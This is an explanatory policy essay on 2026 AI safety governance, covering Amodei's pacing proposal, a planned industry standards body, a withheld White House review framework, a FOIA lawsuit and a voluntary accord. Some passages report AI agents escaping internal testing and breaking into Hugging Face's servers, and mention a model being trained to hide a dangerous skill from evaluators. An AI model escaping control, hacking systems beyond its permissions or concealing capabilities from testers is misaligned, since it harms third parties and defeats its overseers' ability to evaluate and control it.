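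The employees' letter was not fully independent of management. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, and that he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow down. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a company statement in which OpenAI also endorsed the aim, but only as a need to pace development "at some point in the future". Still, each lab could now see that senior people at its rivals were willing to sign their names to the idea, which is a reason to raise p in the two-lab example.

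### Amodei's essay and the nine hours after it

Public pressure rose sharply in the second week of September. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". Lawmakers from both parties responded. Coxon was still hopeful about coordination and thought the summer's incidents had made pacing agreements between American labs "more viable".

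Amodei published his essay at 10:00 a.m. Washington time that Saturday, 12 September. Berkowitz (2026) recorded the responses in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk, who runs the lab SpaceXAI and had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. Hassabis wrote at 7:00 p.m. that the direction was correct but that "the details need working through".

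Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, and the summer's incidents had convinced him that a more capable group of agents with the same faults could do catastrophic damage. He thought that even an extra year or two, spent on making models safer, could greatly reduce the risk. He did not want to halt training. His plan had three steps:

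1. Each frontier lab would give outside evaluators lasting access like that of an employee, so that they could check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify compliance.

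The evaluators come first because they make it possible to check the other promises. Amodei pointed out that banking regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks, and he committed Anthropic to this step whether or not anyone followed. Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. Both companies made their promises publicly, and neither made its promise conditional on a wider agreement.

The rest of the plan got only general support, and none of the endorsements included a date or a limit on training. Musk added that research was unlikely to slow down, though companies could hold new capabilities back from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Amodei, by contrast, wanted to slow the improvement of the models. The chief executives had agreed on a direction, but their definitions of "slow" could still prove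 incompatible.

Governments were less welcoming. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Their opposition matters to the coordination argument because the American labs are also racing Chinese developers. Amodei accepted that the American labs could slow down only by as much as their lead, since otherwise the Chinese developers would pull ahead.

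In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The payoff table treats the two labs as equals, so it doesn't show that a slowdown that keeps the labs in their present order is worth more to the leader than to a lab in fourth place.

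Amodei also argued that "society must have a say" in how people use AI, and that pacing would leave more time for public deliberation. His argument treats the speed of AI as something the labs can change, whereas the usual objection is that deliberation is too slow for AI. It leaves open who should take part in deciding the pace.

### The private talks and the standards body

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported on 13 September that the three companies had discussed such a body before Amodei's essay appeared. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two. People familiar with the discussions told CNN that Hassabis's July proposal had prompted them, in a story that Scripps News ran as *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*. One of these people said the talks would continue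 with or without the Trump administration.

Hassabis had wanted the government to oversee the body. The White House drafted an executive order on a joint public-private regulator, but the work stalled after Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, opposed it. This account comes from 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. Zuckerberg had reportedly also advised Trump against the idea in a phone call. If the reports are right, private lobbying helped block the version of the plan with public oversight.

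The White House then told the three labs to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further. On 13 September, Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, similarly said he saw "no consensus" among the companies and wanted their leaders to work out standards alongside the government. The labs were asking for a government penalty so that they could trust one another, but the government wanted them to agree first.

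Business Today reported that Altman told OpenAI's staff the labs would have to create the body without relying on the US government to lead. That differs from OpenAI's position in June, although the company could still want governments to take over eventually.

By late September the plan had a provisional name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three labs hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its planned work included:

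- supporting tests by outsiders before a lab releases a model;
- writing rules for how labs report safety and security incidents;
- spelling out how labs should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made;
- accrediting independent auditors.

The last two would fill gaps that critics had found in the 2023 White House commitments. The labs had also approached Sriram Krishnan, a former Trump White House adviser, about becoming chief executive, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). But the organisers had not settled whether SAFA would test models itself or how it would divide the work with the Commerce Department's testing centre.

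They also had not decided who could join. They expected to leave Meta and many open-source developers out of the first round of assessments, though SAFA's standards could apply later if those developers' models became capable enough. This keeps the group small but leaves out a large company whose chief executive opposes the idea. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reported that Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, a smaller Canadian AI company, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needed guardrails but objected to who was writing them.

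As far as the public record shows, the labs had not launched SAFA or published its standards by early December, though the deadline they had hoped for had not yet passed. The talks seem to have produced a fairly detailed plan for an organisation, but no known limit on what any lab may build. Meanwhile, the labs had signed a separate voluntary accord at the White House, and Anthropic had asked for a waiver from antitrust law that OpenAI considered unnecessary for safety work.

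### From voluntary steps to proposed law

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole.

The proposals are more specific than September's. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reported that a lab would have to assess a model's risks before training it, before using it internally and before selling it. Government agencies or licensed independent organisations would test models, and a regulator could ban the release of any that were too dangerous. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported that a lab would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next. A fixed waiting period is useful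 in a pacing agreement because an inspector can check a date more easily than a general promise to be careful.

The case for negotiating in private is strongest when no law is expected soon. Amodei wrote that only a legal mandate could ensure that every company complied. If Congress penalised racing, each lab would have a reason to slow down that did not depend on a secret bargain with its rivals. The labs would still have to tell legislators what is technically possible, but they could do most of that in public hearings and put sensitive facts in confidential annexes.

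David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", because large labs could absorb its costs and small ones could not. Amodei did try to limit the industry's gains from it. He wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and did not want compliance to protect a company from lawsuits, according to passages Zvi quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He also wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

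Anthropic also announced that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, while continuing smaller-scale research. A lab in the two-lab example would never slow down alone, as Anthropic did, but small exceptions are possible in practice. A six-week delay does little harm to a company near the front, and Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion in a share sale earlier that month. OpenAI had also cancelled a release in September over safety concerns. The labs can evidently slow down a little by themselves, and the prisoner's dilemma applies to delays long enough to make them lose their place.

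The evaluators have had a harder time than the September promises suggested. Anthropic has begun working with them, but Zvi, whose newsletter follows AI policy, thought that the labs had not given them an employee's full access, partly to protect intellectual property. Confidential inspection can replace secret bargaining only if the labs give inspectors enough access.

### Did the essay or the talks bring the labs together?

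The fastest agreement visible to outsiders followed a public essay, which Amodei's rivals endorsed within nine hours. The private talks had not led to any announcement. This is some evidence against the claim that competitors need privacy to agree quickly.

The private talks may have made it easier for rival leaders to respond quickly to the essay. Altman hinted in an interview released the same day that he was having private conversations with other AI leaders, and Hassabis linked his endorsement to his own July proposal. If they already knew roughly what Amodei wanted, they could answer at once without fear of being the only one to do so. This explanation fits Musk less well, because he was the first to reply and the reports of the talks name only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

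Public alarm probably mattered at least as much. Midterm elections were less than eight weeks away and legislators were demanding action, so a chief executive who ignored the essay would have looked reckless. In terms of the two-lab example, publicity raised the penalty for racing alone, which a private conversation could not have done.

However, comparing the speed of the talks directly with that of the endorsements would be unfair. Posting support for a direction on X takes almost no effort, while a standards body needs members, money and tests that its founders accept even when their own models fail. A lab might want to make an offer on those subjects and withdraw it quietly. The leak of 13 September did not end the talks, so the labs did not need to keep the talks' existence secret. Whether they needed to keep the offers secret is harder to judge, because the public has not seen any offer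 from one lab to another.

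## What did the private negotiations of 2026 produce?

Besides talking to one another about a standards body, the leading labs negotiated privately with the US government in 2026 and reached two agreements. The White House has refused to publish one, a framework for pre-release review. President Trump posted the other, a single page of safety promises, on social media. The same administration made both within about two months, with many of the same companies, so comparing them gives some idea of how much it matters whether the public can read the text.

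### The order of 2 June

Trump signed the executive order behind the framework on 2 June, after putting off a similar one in May. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that the earlier version gave the government 90 days to review a new model, that the final version gave it 30, and that Politico called the change the industry's "latest victory". But the companies did not get everything they wanted. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) described the order as a shift from the administration's hands-off approach to AI.

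The order told federal agencies to set up a review procedure within 60 days. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which a nonprofit of that name filed when it sued for the framework's text, outlines the procedure:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. Officials decide with the help of classified tests, which also set the threshold a model must reach to be covered.
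3. The developer gives the government up to 30 days of exclusive access to a covered model.
4. Selected "trusted partners" get the model before the general public does.

Developers take part voluntarily. The order says it creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

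Events later in June made "voluntary" less reassuring. On 12 June the Commerce Department gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with an export-control order that took two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, offline worldwide. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. According to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), OpenAI agreed in the same weeks, at the government's request, to limit its new models to partners officials had vetted. Neither company was following the framework, because officials had not finished it. But any company later deciding whether to volunteer a model knew that the government had other ways to restrict it.

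The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency share responsibility for the classified tests, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. The administration had cut the cybersecurity agency's staff by a third and forced out nearly all of its senior career officials. The order gave no role to the Commerce Department's own testing centre, then called CAISI and now CAISSI, although the centre was already making agreements with developers to evaluate their models. A department spokesperson declined to answer questions about the omission, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*.

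The omission affects how independent the reviews can be. A specialist centre with its own staff and published methods can build a reputation for judging models on their merits, though it would still answer to the administration. Under the framework, officials from several parts of the administration reportedly review models together, so a senator who wanted to know why a model had passed would not know whom to summon.

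### What outsiders have pieced together

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft of the White House's AI framework before the 1 August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. On 3 August a White House official said the framework was complete but would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The official said that even if things were unclassified, that did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

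The next day officials went through the framework with companies at the White House. Forlini lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies among the attendees. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026), a source says that only a handful of companies were in the room when the framework was discussed. The accounts may describe different sessions, since Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* mentions several staff-level meetings that day. Nolan reports that the companies agreed to the arrangement.

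Almost everything the public knows about the contents comes from unnamed people who attended these meetings or heard about them. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework applies to closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either the capabilities or the risks. During the 30 days, developers and officials would have to keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. Employees would have limited access.

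Nolan took this to mean that the company's own staff could not freely use the model while the government examined it. If so, the framework restricts internal use, which earlier proposals often missed. A lab can use a powerful model internally long before selling it, and a review limited to the public launch misses the risks of that use.

Other reported details suggest the opposite. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. In July, agents that had escaped during OpenAI's internal testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At least one of the models behind those agents was unreleased, so a review just before launch would have come too late to prevent the attack. Without the framework's text, outsiders cannot tell whether it addresses this problem elsewhere.

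The framework also leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Axios reported that it includes an explicit statement that nothing in it restricts such models after their release. Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, champions open models, had staff at the August meetings, and Huang had met Trump and the commerce secretary the week before. The timing is suggestive but does not show that Huang obtained the exemption. There is also a practical reason for it, since officials can hardly recall a model that thousands of people have already copied. According to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, officials told companies on 4 August that they were considering whether to include open-weight models after all.

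### Objections from left and right

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns for enforceable federal rules on advanced AI, objected on the day the news broke. In Rocco's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*, its president, Brad Carson, compared AI companies with banks. He said that a bank's outside auditors have to understand what counts as a violation, and savers need to know that the bank meets strong standards. He argued that the administration shut out Congress, independent experts and the public by keeping the framework secret. The week before, his group and a coalition of AI policy, safety and research leaders had asked the administration to open an independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack and use the findings to write a clear, rules-based process for assessing advanced systems.

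Carson's comparison is useful partly because bank supervision is also rather secretive. Supervisors do not publish everything they find inside a bank, but its customers and competitors can read the rules. The White House, by contrast, withheld both the rules and the findings.

Smaller developers worried about the commercial effects of being exempt from review. Exemption might help them catch up with the leaders by leaving them fewer obstacles, but it might also drive customers toward closed models that seemed to have government approval. Companies working with open weights told Nolan that they did not know whether they could submit a model even if they wanted to. A published definition would have answered this, and it is hard to see what security interest required leaving them uncertain.

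People who usually disagree about regulation disliked the arrangement too, objecting that outsiders could not check how officials used their power. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, worried about too much government power. He called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI, worried that the wrong part of government held the power. She said oversight belonged "where it can be seen and questioned".

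Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, objected for a different reason. Forlini reported that he called the decision "baffling" and said the country could not regulate its most important technology by "secret, voluntary rules". He was objecting to the combination of secrecy and voluntary rules. Secrecy is easier to accept in a system with legal force, where a court or a congressional committee can examine what officials do, but the framework has no such oversight. Voluntary rules work better when the public can see who is following them, which it cannot do here.

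The accountability objection from 2023 is therefore stronger here. Critics of the White House commitments could at least read the promises and compare them with what the companies did. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company has followed the framework because they do not know its terms.

### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

On 7 August Protect Democracy asked four federal bodies for the text under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives people a right to government records unless one of nine exemptions applies. It also asked which companies were taking part and what law authorised the programme. The Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that coordinates cybersecurity policy, replied that it would need more than 20 days because it had too few resources to search. By the end of August none of the four had produced a record.

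The group sued on 1 September and asked the court to order disclosure by the end of that month. Its main argument for urgency was that people needed the missing records for decisions they had to make. Congress was debating whether to extend a law that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. That protection was due to expire on 30 September, and GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which agencies and AI companies find and fix software flaws, relied on it. The government had published a press release about GOLD EAGLE but not its terms, so legislators had to decide whether to extend the protection without knowing how the programme worked.

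Others wanted the records for their own reasons. The plaintiffs' memorandum mentions California legislators who were voting on AI standards without having seen the federal ones. Supporting statements came from an investor who builds AI start-ups (Chavez (2026), in *Declaration of Tom Chavez*) and from the head of a company that makes AI software for lawyers (Rothrock (2026), in *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock*). Rothrock's company had already sued the United States in June.

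In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) gave Protect Democracy's deeper reason for distrust, writing that the administration had used its regulatory power to set companies against one another and had retaliated against AI companies that restricted the use of their technology. A secret list of trusted partners would let officials reward friends unnoticed. There is no public evidence that they have, but secrecy would make such evidence hard to find.

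In mid-September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four kinds of record. The government found 30 records, totalling 60 pages. On 30 October it refused to release any of them, despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the index that came with the refusal, which describes each record without revealing its contents.

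| Record | Pages | Date | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July 2026 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May 2026 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling labs which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 protects national security information, and the government wrote that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". Exemption 3 applies when another law requires secrecy, and the government cited the 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information that also supports GOLD EAGLE. Exemption 4 covers confidential business information, and Exemption 5 covers internal deliberations, presidential communications and legal advice.

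The earliest messages to labs in the index date from 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were already deciding who could have early access to a new model while they were still writing the rules. The only document the government offered on its legal authority is an unpublished draft of an order, which it says is privileged. The public therefore still doesn't know which law, if any, the government thinks allows it to run the programme. The index lists no document setting out the terms for companies in GOLD EAGLE, although Protect Democracy had asked for them.

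Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these exemptions in the documents it reviewed in early November. The refusal states the government's position, and a judge may still reject some or all of it.

### How much of the framework needs to be secret?

The White House has argued that parts of the evaluation must stay secret because national security tests can contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. This argument is persuasive for the tests themselves. A developer who knew the questions could train a model to hide a dangerous skill, and an attacker could learn which skills officials most feared and how well existing models performed. Protect Democracy accepts this and did not ask for the tests or the thresholds.

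The case for hiding the threshold is a little weaker. The order lets officials share it with developers as they see fit, so secrecy does not keep it from the people best placed to exploit it by building a model that falls just short and escapes review. Secrecy may still keep the threshold from foreign intelligence services, which is a respectable reason for it.

There are also good reasons to keep some of the framework secret. Axios reported that it was supposed to set requirements for cybersecurity and insider threats while the government has access to an unreleased model. A precise account of where officials keep the model and how they guard it would help a thief. Whether to publish the names of the trusted partners is harder to decide. The names could show an attacker which companies had used a new model to repair their systems and which had not. But the government's stated reason for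 withholding them is that it took them from confidential customer lists, which doesn't explain why it cannot publish its criteria for approving partners.

Protect Democracy replies that officials can publish the procedure and keep the test contents secret. It wants the text, the terms, the participants and the criteria for access published. Much of the procedure is already public, because the order announced the 30-day window, the voluntary status and the existence of trusted partners. It is hard to believe that national security would suffer if people also knew which office runs a review, what happens when a model does badly, or whether a company can appeal.

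The government made its case harder to defend by withholding all seven pages. FOIA requires an agency to release any parts of a record it can reasonably separate from the secret ones. The government said in its letter of 30 October that there were none, although officials had gone through the framework with a group of competing companies. Exemption 5 also seems a poor fit, since it mostly protects advice that stays inside the government, and this was a finished document that officials had shared outside it.

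Exemption 1 applies only to properly classified information, but the official's August remark about unclassified material seemed to mean that the framework was not classified. Officials may have classified it later, as the rules sometimes allow, or the official may have spoken loosely. Either way, the public explanation changed from simple unwillingness to publish into a claim of grave danger.

OpenAI's conduct after the Hugging Face attack shows that people who handle dangerous models can explain their procedures without publishing everything they know. On 26 August, about six weeks after the incident, the company published a 37-page report on why its safeguards had failed and what it would change. The same day METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups that OpenAI had invited to investigate, published their own analysis of roughly 1,300 transcripts. Both reports gave far more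 detail about sensitive failures than the government has released about its reviews. The comparison is rough because OpenAI was describing an attack that had already happened, while the framework describes protections still in use.

On balance, the security case justifies redacting passages of the framework, perhaps long ones, and keeping the tests classified, but not hiding the legal basis or the steps of a review. The seven pages may contain more sensitive detail than outsiders suppose. A judge can check by reading them in private, and then decide which parts the government may withhold.

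### The accord of 29 September

Eight weeks after the August meeting, Trump and leaders of six companies signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. By then the summer's incidents and Amodei's first essay on pacing had made AI safety a prominent political issue. Trump published the document on Truth Social, his social media platform. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, one of its two pages contains only signatures.

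Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, for OpenAI. Elon Musk also signed, but sources disagree about his company's name. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* calls it xAI, Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* calls it SpaceXAI, and a later White House statement calls it SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, which had joined the 2023 commitments, did not sign. The accord is also called the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", after the term that Trump ordered federal agencies that day to use instead of "artificial intelligence". The new term presumably also explains the extra "S" in CAISSI.

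Each company promised to set up four layers of checks:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release. The controls cover areas such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. **An internal team.** Its staff check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
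3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** The auditor independently assesses whether the controls work.
4. **A committee of the board.** Independent directors receive reports from the internal team and the auditors, and see that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update standards and best practices. According to the text, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

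The new promises are in some ways stronger than the commitments of 2023, which did not oblige a company to fix a danger it had found. They start to apply during training, when the summer's escapes took place, and in two places require the company to fix the problems it finds. Outside auditors were among the improvements that Morar and Trivedi asked for in 2023.

The accord is also narrower, since none of its four points mentions privacy, bias or the labelling of AI-generated images, all of which appeared in 2023. Kak's complaint that private talks leave out what companies find inconvenient would apply here at least as well. The four points also don't limit how fast a company can develop its models, a limit Amodei had proposed 17 days earlier, or require a company to delay a launch until it has fixed a fault.

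The most serious gap is that none of the four points gives the findings to the government or the public. The auditors and the internal team report to a committee of the company's own board. This is a real check inside the company, since independent directors can question executives and help to remove them, but directors owe their duties mainly to the company. The signatories wrote that the four layers would give the public confidence, yet people would have to rely on the company's account of what its auditor had found.

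### "Morally binding"

The accord includes no penalties or new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters he was seeing "tremendous self-policing". Duball concluded in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would stick to self-regulation for the major developers. According to Tom's Hardware, Trump also dismissed the labs' warnings about losing control of AI as hoaxes. A moral obligation depends on someone objecting when a company breaks it, and Trump may not object strongly if he doubts the danger.

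The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published the fullest defence, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. It argued that voluntary promises can change as quickly as the technology, and that letting each lab choose its own auditor avoids the problems of government licensing. Auditors could also find weaknesses before anyone was harmed. If something did go wrong, their records would help the public and the courts distinguish recklessness from an accident. And because the promises are public, the FTC might act against a company that broke them, as lawyers had argued about the 2023 commitments.

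The point about courts is a good one, because a court can order a company to hand over an audit report in a lawsuit even if the company never intended to publish it. An executive who knows this has a reason to take the auditor's warnings seriously. The claim that audits will reassure the public is weaker, since the public may never see them. A company that hires, pays and can replace its own auditor also has some influence over how hard the auditor looks. Financial auditors face the same pressure, but they work to detailed legal standards, and the accord sets none for AI.

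Even the Cato Institute complained that the accord covers companies' obligations at length but doesn't make clear when, how and on what grounds the government may intervene. It also wondered how long a voluntary scheme could last. Anthropic, one of the signatories, had already faced government intervention in June, when it lost two models to an export-control order.

Critics of self-regulation could cite Amodei, who had signed the accord but still wrote in November that only a legal mandate could make every company comply. He evidently saw the accord as worth having but too weak to rely on. That seems fair, since the accord calls for companies to install sensible checks but lets them decide how strict the checks will be.

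### From four points to five dates

The accord contained no deadlines. On 3 December, nine weeks after the signing, officials met the six companies to set some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the news first came from Semafor, which cited an administration official, and that the White House published the commitments later that evening. The companies now have to do the following:

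| What each company agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

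These dates are useful because they are easy to check. By New Year's Day, anyone can ask each company whether it has hired an auditor, and a company that cannot answer will look bad. Some labs already had safety teams and worked with outside evaluators, so their first steps may be little more than renaming existing arrangements.

Oddly, the companies have to hire auditors a month before they need to have the standards that the auditors will check. There is also no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could meet every deadline without completing one. The commitment to a board meeting is only an aim, according to the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

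The published timetable also does not specify who the auditors will be or what would qualify them. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had been planning would accredit auditors, but it may not exist by the December deadline. The companies may therefore choose their auditors before anyone has agreed on what makes a good one. If the body later accredits the same firms, outsiders will have reason to ask whether it wrote its standards to fit the companies' choices.

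A White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force oversees the accord. Its chairman is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. This arrangement is close to what Trahan warned against in August, which was burying AI oversight in the national security apparatus. So far the task force has been more open about the accord than the administration was about the framework, since it published the deadlines on the day of the meeting. But the timetable doesn't require it to publish what the companies tell it in January.

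### The two agreements side by side

On the four features that people mean by "closed-door", the agreements differ less than their reputations suggest.

| | Pre-release review framework | Joint Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part? | Officials and invited AI companies; three labs commented on a draft | Trump, other senior politicians and six companies |
| Could outsiders watch? | No | Apparently not, though Trump spoke to reporters |
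| Is the text public? | No; the government has withheld all seven pages | Yes, in full |
| Can anyone enforce it? | No known penalties, but the government has other powers over releases | No penalties; perhaps the FTC, if a company breaks its word |

The clear difference between the accord and the framework is that only the accord's text was published. Publication let the Cato Institute point out within weeks what the accord omitted, and in December it let reporters compare the new deadlines with the original promises. Anyone who has read one page can embarrass a company that ignores the accord. Three months of requests and litigation over the framework have revealed only its title, date and page count.

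Publishing the accord did not change who had taken part in writing it. No consumer group, union or independent researcher signed it, and the public has not seen a draft or learned what any company refused to accept. Critics who object to who takes part in the negotiations have the same complaint about both agreements.

The accord was also much easier to publish because it contains general promises, with no test thresholds and no description of how anyone guards an unreleased model. Trump could post it safely, but that doesn't prove he could safely post the whole framework. Anyone can now read what the companies have promised to check about themselves. The more important question is what the government will do when it thinks a model is too dangerous to release. If the answer is written down anywhere, it is probably in the seven pages that remain secret.

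## Is private negotiation faster than an open process?

Private talks have usually produced a text sooner than open ones. In September 2026, six companies signed an accord at the White House 17 days after Amodei's essay on pacing came out, whereas the European Union took more than two and a half years to agree on its AI Act. But the Act has 113 articles and provides for large fines, while the accord has 308 words and no penalties, so which method is faster depends on what it should produce.

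Speed can be measured by the time until the parties agree on a text or the time until somebody has a legal duty to follow it. For safety, the time until companies behave differently matters most. Companies may change before the duty begins, if they prepare early, or they may not change at all.

Private deals reach an agreed text fastest, though the privacy itself may have little to do with it. The host invites only the parties it needs and can drop a subject that one of them dislikes. If two companies disagree about a promise, vaguer wording may satisfy both. A voluntary deal also skips steps that the law requires in other processes, such as committee hearings, votes and public comment on a draft.

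The comparison also depends on the start date used for each process. A bill has a recorded date of introduction, but outsiders seldom learn when private talks started, so they tend to count from the first event that became public. This makes private processes look shorter than they were.

### Seven timelines

| Process | Count starts | Text settled | Days | Legal duty begins | Length and force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
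| White House commitments | 4 May 2023, meeting with chief executives | 21 July 2023 | 78 | None | Eight promises, no penalties |
| Pre-release review framework | 2 June 2026, executive order | 1 August 2026 | 60 | None | Seven unpublished pages, voluntary |
| White House accord | 12 September 2026, Amodei's essay | 29 September 2026 | 17 | None | 308 words, no penalties |
| EU AI Act | 21 April 2021, official proposal | 8 December 2023, political deal | 961 | 2 August 2025 for general-purpose models | 113 articles, fines |
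| EU code of practice | 30 September 2024, opening meeting | 10 July 2025 | 283 | None of its own, but it explains duties in the Act | Three chapters, voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | 7 January 2025, bill introduced | 13 September 2025, bill passed | 249 | 1 January 2026 | State law, fines up to $1 million |
| New York's RAISE Act | 5 March 2025, bill introduced | 12 June 2025, bill passed, but later amended | 99 | 1 January 2027 | State law, fines up to $3 million |

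The three private processes all began earlier than the table suggests. White House staff were talking to companies by April 2023. The order behind the review framework allowed 60 days, but Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that officials had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on an order in the spring. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026) reports that the White House withdrew a later version in May, after technology leaders had gathered for the signing. Counting from the spring briefings would add at least several weeks to the framework's timeline.

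The figure of 17 days is the least reliable of all because it starts from Amodei's essay, which is a convenient public event but did not open negotiations on the accord. The White House has not disclosed when drafting began.

It is also doubtful that the companies had agreed to the framework by 1 August. The government met its own deadline, but that is easier than getting competitors to accept a text. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the framework's details before the meeting of 4 August. Three of them had reportedly commented on a draft, so Semafor may have meant the finished version.

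None of the three private agreements created a legal duty, but part of the 2023 bargain became compulsory for a time. On 30 October 2023, only 101 days after the companies made their promises, Biden signed an executive order directing the Commerce Department to require developers of the largest models to report their safety test results. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Congress has passed no general AI law to replace it.

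California's SB 53 was faster by this measure than any of the private processes. It imposed duties on frontier developers 359 days after a senator introduced it.

Governments can act faster still when they already have the legal power. The export-control order of June 2026 gave Anthropic a ninety-minute deadline. According to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, the Federal Trade Commission disclosed on 30 September that it had spent weeks investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over the summer's incidents. The commission did not have to negotiate a new text with the companies first.

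Dates for changed behaviour are much harder to find. AI Central, a newsletter critical of the large labs, argues that every signatory of the September accord already had the controls it described. If so, the companies could comply immediately because they had almost nothing to change. The newsletter's claim is probably too sweeping, since the later timetable gave the companies until January to adopt minimum standards, but it shows how a fast agreement can have a small effect. Companies will usually take longer to carry out an agreement that requires more changes.

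### California and New York

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had first introduced a tougher California bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to test them for catastrophic risks and take precautions, and let the state sue those that didn't. The legislature passed it after a long public fight, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and asked a group of experts for advice. The group published a draft report in March 2025, took comments, and published the final version in June.

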